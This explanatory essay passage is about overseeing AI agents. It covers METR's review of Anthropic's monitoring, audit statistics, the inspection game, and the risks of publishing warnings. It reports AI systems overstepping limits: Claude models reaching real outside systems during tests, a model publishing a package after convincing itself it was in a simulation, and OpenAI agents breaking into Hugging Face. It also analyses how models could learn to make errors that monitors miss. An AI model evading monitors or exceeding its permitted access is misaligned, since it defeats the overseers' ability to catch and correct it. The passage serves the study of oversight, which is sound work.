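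Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's review but did neither. METR made minor changes after the company's feedback but kept all its conclusions. By then, Anthropic had already extended asynchronous monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. These changes address gaps in coverage, but not METR's doubt about whether Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk.

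### Incidents discovered months later

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for such cases.

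An AI agent searched for transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access. It gathered about 141,000, and Anthropic found three incidents among them. The search missed another set of transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while preparing material for METR. That set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million (1.9%). Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. This result is reassuring, though four known cases are a small test.

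Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the models were trying to avoid detection, but the January incident still went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office of US Representative Casar objected in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

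Even an independent reviewer can read too much into a period with no known incidents. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the model had been in use for weeks without a major incident. The January incident had already happened by then, in a test rather than in ordinary use, but nobody knew about it.

### When errors depend on the flagger

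In the earlier worked example, a flagger with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate checked 10,000 outputs, 50 of them bad. The next table shows what happens if the system makes some of those 50 errors only where this flagger will not mark them. The false positive rate stays the same, and the reviewer can still open 300 outputs.

| | No errors hidden | 25 hidden | All 50 hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
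| Precision of the flags | 8.3% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Share of unflagged outputs that are bad | 0.05% | 0.29% | 0.53% |
| Bad outputs found by opening 300 flagged ones | 25 | 13 | 0 |
| Bad outputs found by opening 300 at random | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In the last column, every flagged output is good, and an unflagged output is slightly more likely to be bad than one chosen at random. The flagger still raises about 498 flags, so the reviewer's workload doesn't change.

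If a system's errors are accidental, a flagger's precision last month is a fair guide to its precision this month, provided that the system and its tasks stay the same. The flagger may have a blind spot, but that blind spot stays in the same place, so a reviewer who learns of it can direct checks there. If the errors depend on what the flagger can detect, its past record covers only the errors it caught, and improving it may change where the next errors occur.

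A model can learn to avoid flags without planning to. If a developer lowers a model's reward whenever a monitor flags its output, the model can raise its reward just as well by making errors the monitor does not recognise as by making fewer errors. In 2026, Anthropic paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks and built a new classifier to monitor that training. It modified the classifier to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it.

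Some researchers propose using a weaker model that they have more reason to trust to monitor a stronger one, with people examining the outputs that the monitor rates most suspicious.

### Random audits and the inspection game

Random audits avoid part of the problem because the overseen system cannot influence which outputs the reviewer opens. Game theorists use a simple model called the inspection game to study the incentives these audits create. The model also applies to tax audits and arms control.

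A violator gains g from a violation that nobody checks and loses L if caught. Obeying the rules brings no gain or loss. If the reviewer checks each output with probability p, the average payoff from a violation is:

(1 − p) × g − p × L

Suppose the system gains g from a violation that goes unchecked and loses L from one that is checked, and the reviewer checks each output with probability p. The average gain per violation is then (1 − p)g − pL, which is zero or less when p is at least g/(g + L). If g is 1 and L is 9, the reviewer has to check one output in ten at random. Checking only one in 20 would leave an average gain of 0.5 per violation.

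The reviewer in the worked example can check 300 of 10,000 outputs, or 3%. Checking 300 at random deters a violation only if the penalty is at least 32 times the gain. Checking only flagged outputs does nothing to deter a system that can avoid flags. Splitting the checks evenly between random and flagged outputs finds about half as many accidental errors as checking only flagged ones. It also covers 1.6% of the unflagged outputs, which deters a violation only if the penalty is at least 62 times the gain.

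Audits that deter every violation are also hard to justify by their results, because they find none. Suppose a check costs c and prevents a loss of D when it finds a violation. A reviewer who weighed each check separately would stop checking once the violation rate fell below c/D, and violations would become worthwhile again. If the reviewer can't commit to keep checking, then in equilibrium the reviewer checks a share g/(g + L) of outputs and the violator offends at a rate of c/D, where g is the violator's gain from an undetected violation and L is its loss from a detected one. To deter all violations, the reviewer has to keep checking at the required rate even after a long run of clean results.

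### What the game assumes

The formula assumes above all that a check always finds the violation. If it does so only with probability s, the required rate becomes:

p ≥ g / [s × (g + L)]

With the same gain and penalty, a reviewer who recognises half of all violations has to check 20% of outputs instead of 10%. The professional testers who approved Claude Code's actions stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and a reviewer with that rate would have to check about 74% of outputs. If a reviewer recognises less than 10% of violations, even checking every output is not enough to deter them. A random audit therefore needs a careful reviewer, and a quick look at many outputs may deter less than a thorough examination of a few.

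The penalty also has to matter to the violator. A company that is fined loses money, but it is less clear what an AI system loses when its developer catches it. The developer might retrain it, restrict it or stop using it, but these penalties deter the system only if the prospect of them affects its behaviour. Deterrence also fails if the system does not think its action is a real violation. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be an attack if its surroundings were real, but convinced itself that it was still in a simulation.

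A developer can build the penalty into training instead. If g and L are amounts of reward, random checks at the required rate make breaking the rules score worse on average than obeying them, whether or not the model weighs the consequences. But the penalty applies only to violations that the checker recognises. Training could therefore shift the model towards violations that the checker misses, which would reduce s and raise the required rate.

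Finally, the game treats each violation separately and assumes that a penalty can still be imposed afterwards. Repeated violations are easier to catch. If reviewers check a random 3% of outputs and recognise every violation they see, they have a 95% chance of catching at least one violation if there are 100, but only a 3% chance if there is one. Random audits are therefore much better at detecting repeated violations than at preventing a single disastrous one. Anthropic's August report treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. For an irreversible action, a developer needs a measure that can block it in advance.

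### The case for and against published warnings

General warnings can reveal failures that produce no flags. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report disclosed that Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with those filters off. Because the filters were off, they produced no alerts that could have exposed the gap. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report's security findings, the company had not noticed the gap earlier.

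Reviewers can also use a report to decide which work to check more closely. Anthropic lists eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, including hiding weaknesses in code and corrupting the data used to train later models. A reviewer can recognise a change to training data and examine it carefully even if no monitor has flagged it.

thezvi finds the list useful but does not accept it as evidence that the risk is low. Anthropic drew up its defences with these eight threats in mind, so its success against them says little about a threat nobody foresaw. He also objects that the report concentrates on intentional harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and he considers most of the harm in the events around that attack incidental to what the agents were trying to do. A general warning can have a blind spot too.

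Ratings such as "low" are also vague. A reviewer cannot use them to decide which output to open, and it is hard to say what would prove them wrong. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control.

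A threshold gives reviewers something more definite to dispute. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, the point at which extra caution should begin. But companies can revise their thresholds, as Anthropic did for automated research in the August report.

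The remaining objection is that a public warning also informs the overseen system. AI models learn from public text, and many can search the web. A detailed account of what a monitor misses could help a model that was trying to avoid flags, which is a reason to keep some details private. But secrecy also has a drawback, since METR formed its lower opinion of Anthropic's monitoring from examples that the public could not see.

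The inspection game suggests that the rate of checking can be public as long as the choice of outputs to check stays unpredictable. A random audit still works if the violator knows the rate, and it can deter only if the violator expects checks. Publishing a particular monitor's weaknesses is riskier, because knowing them makes it easier to avoid a flag.

An independent evaluator can examine details that a company keeps private. For the November review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.
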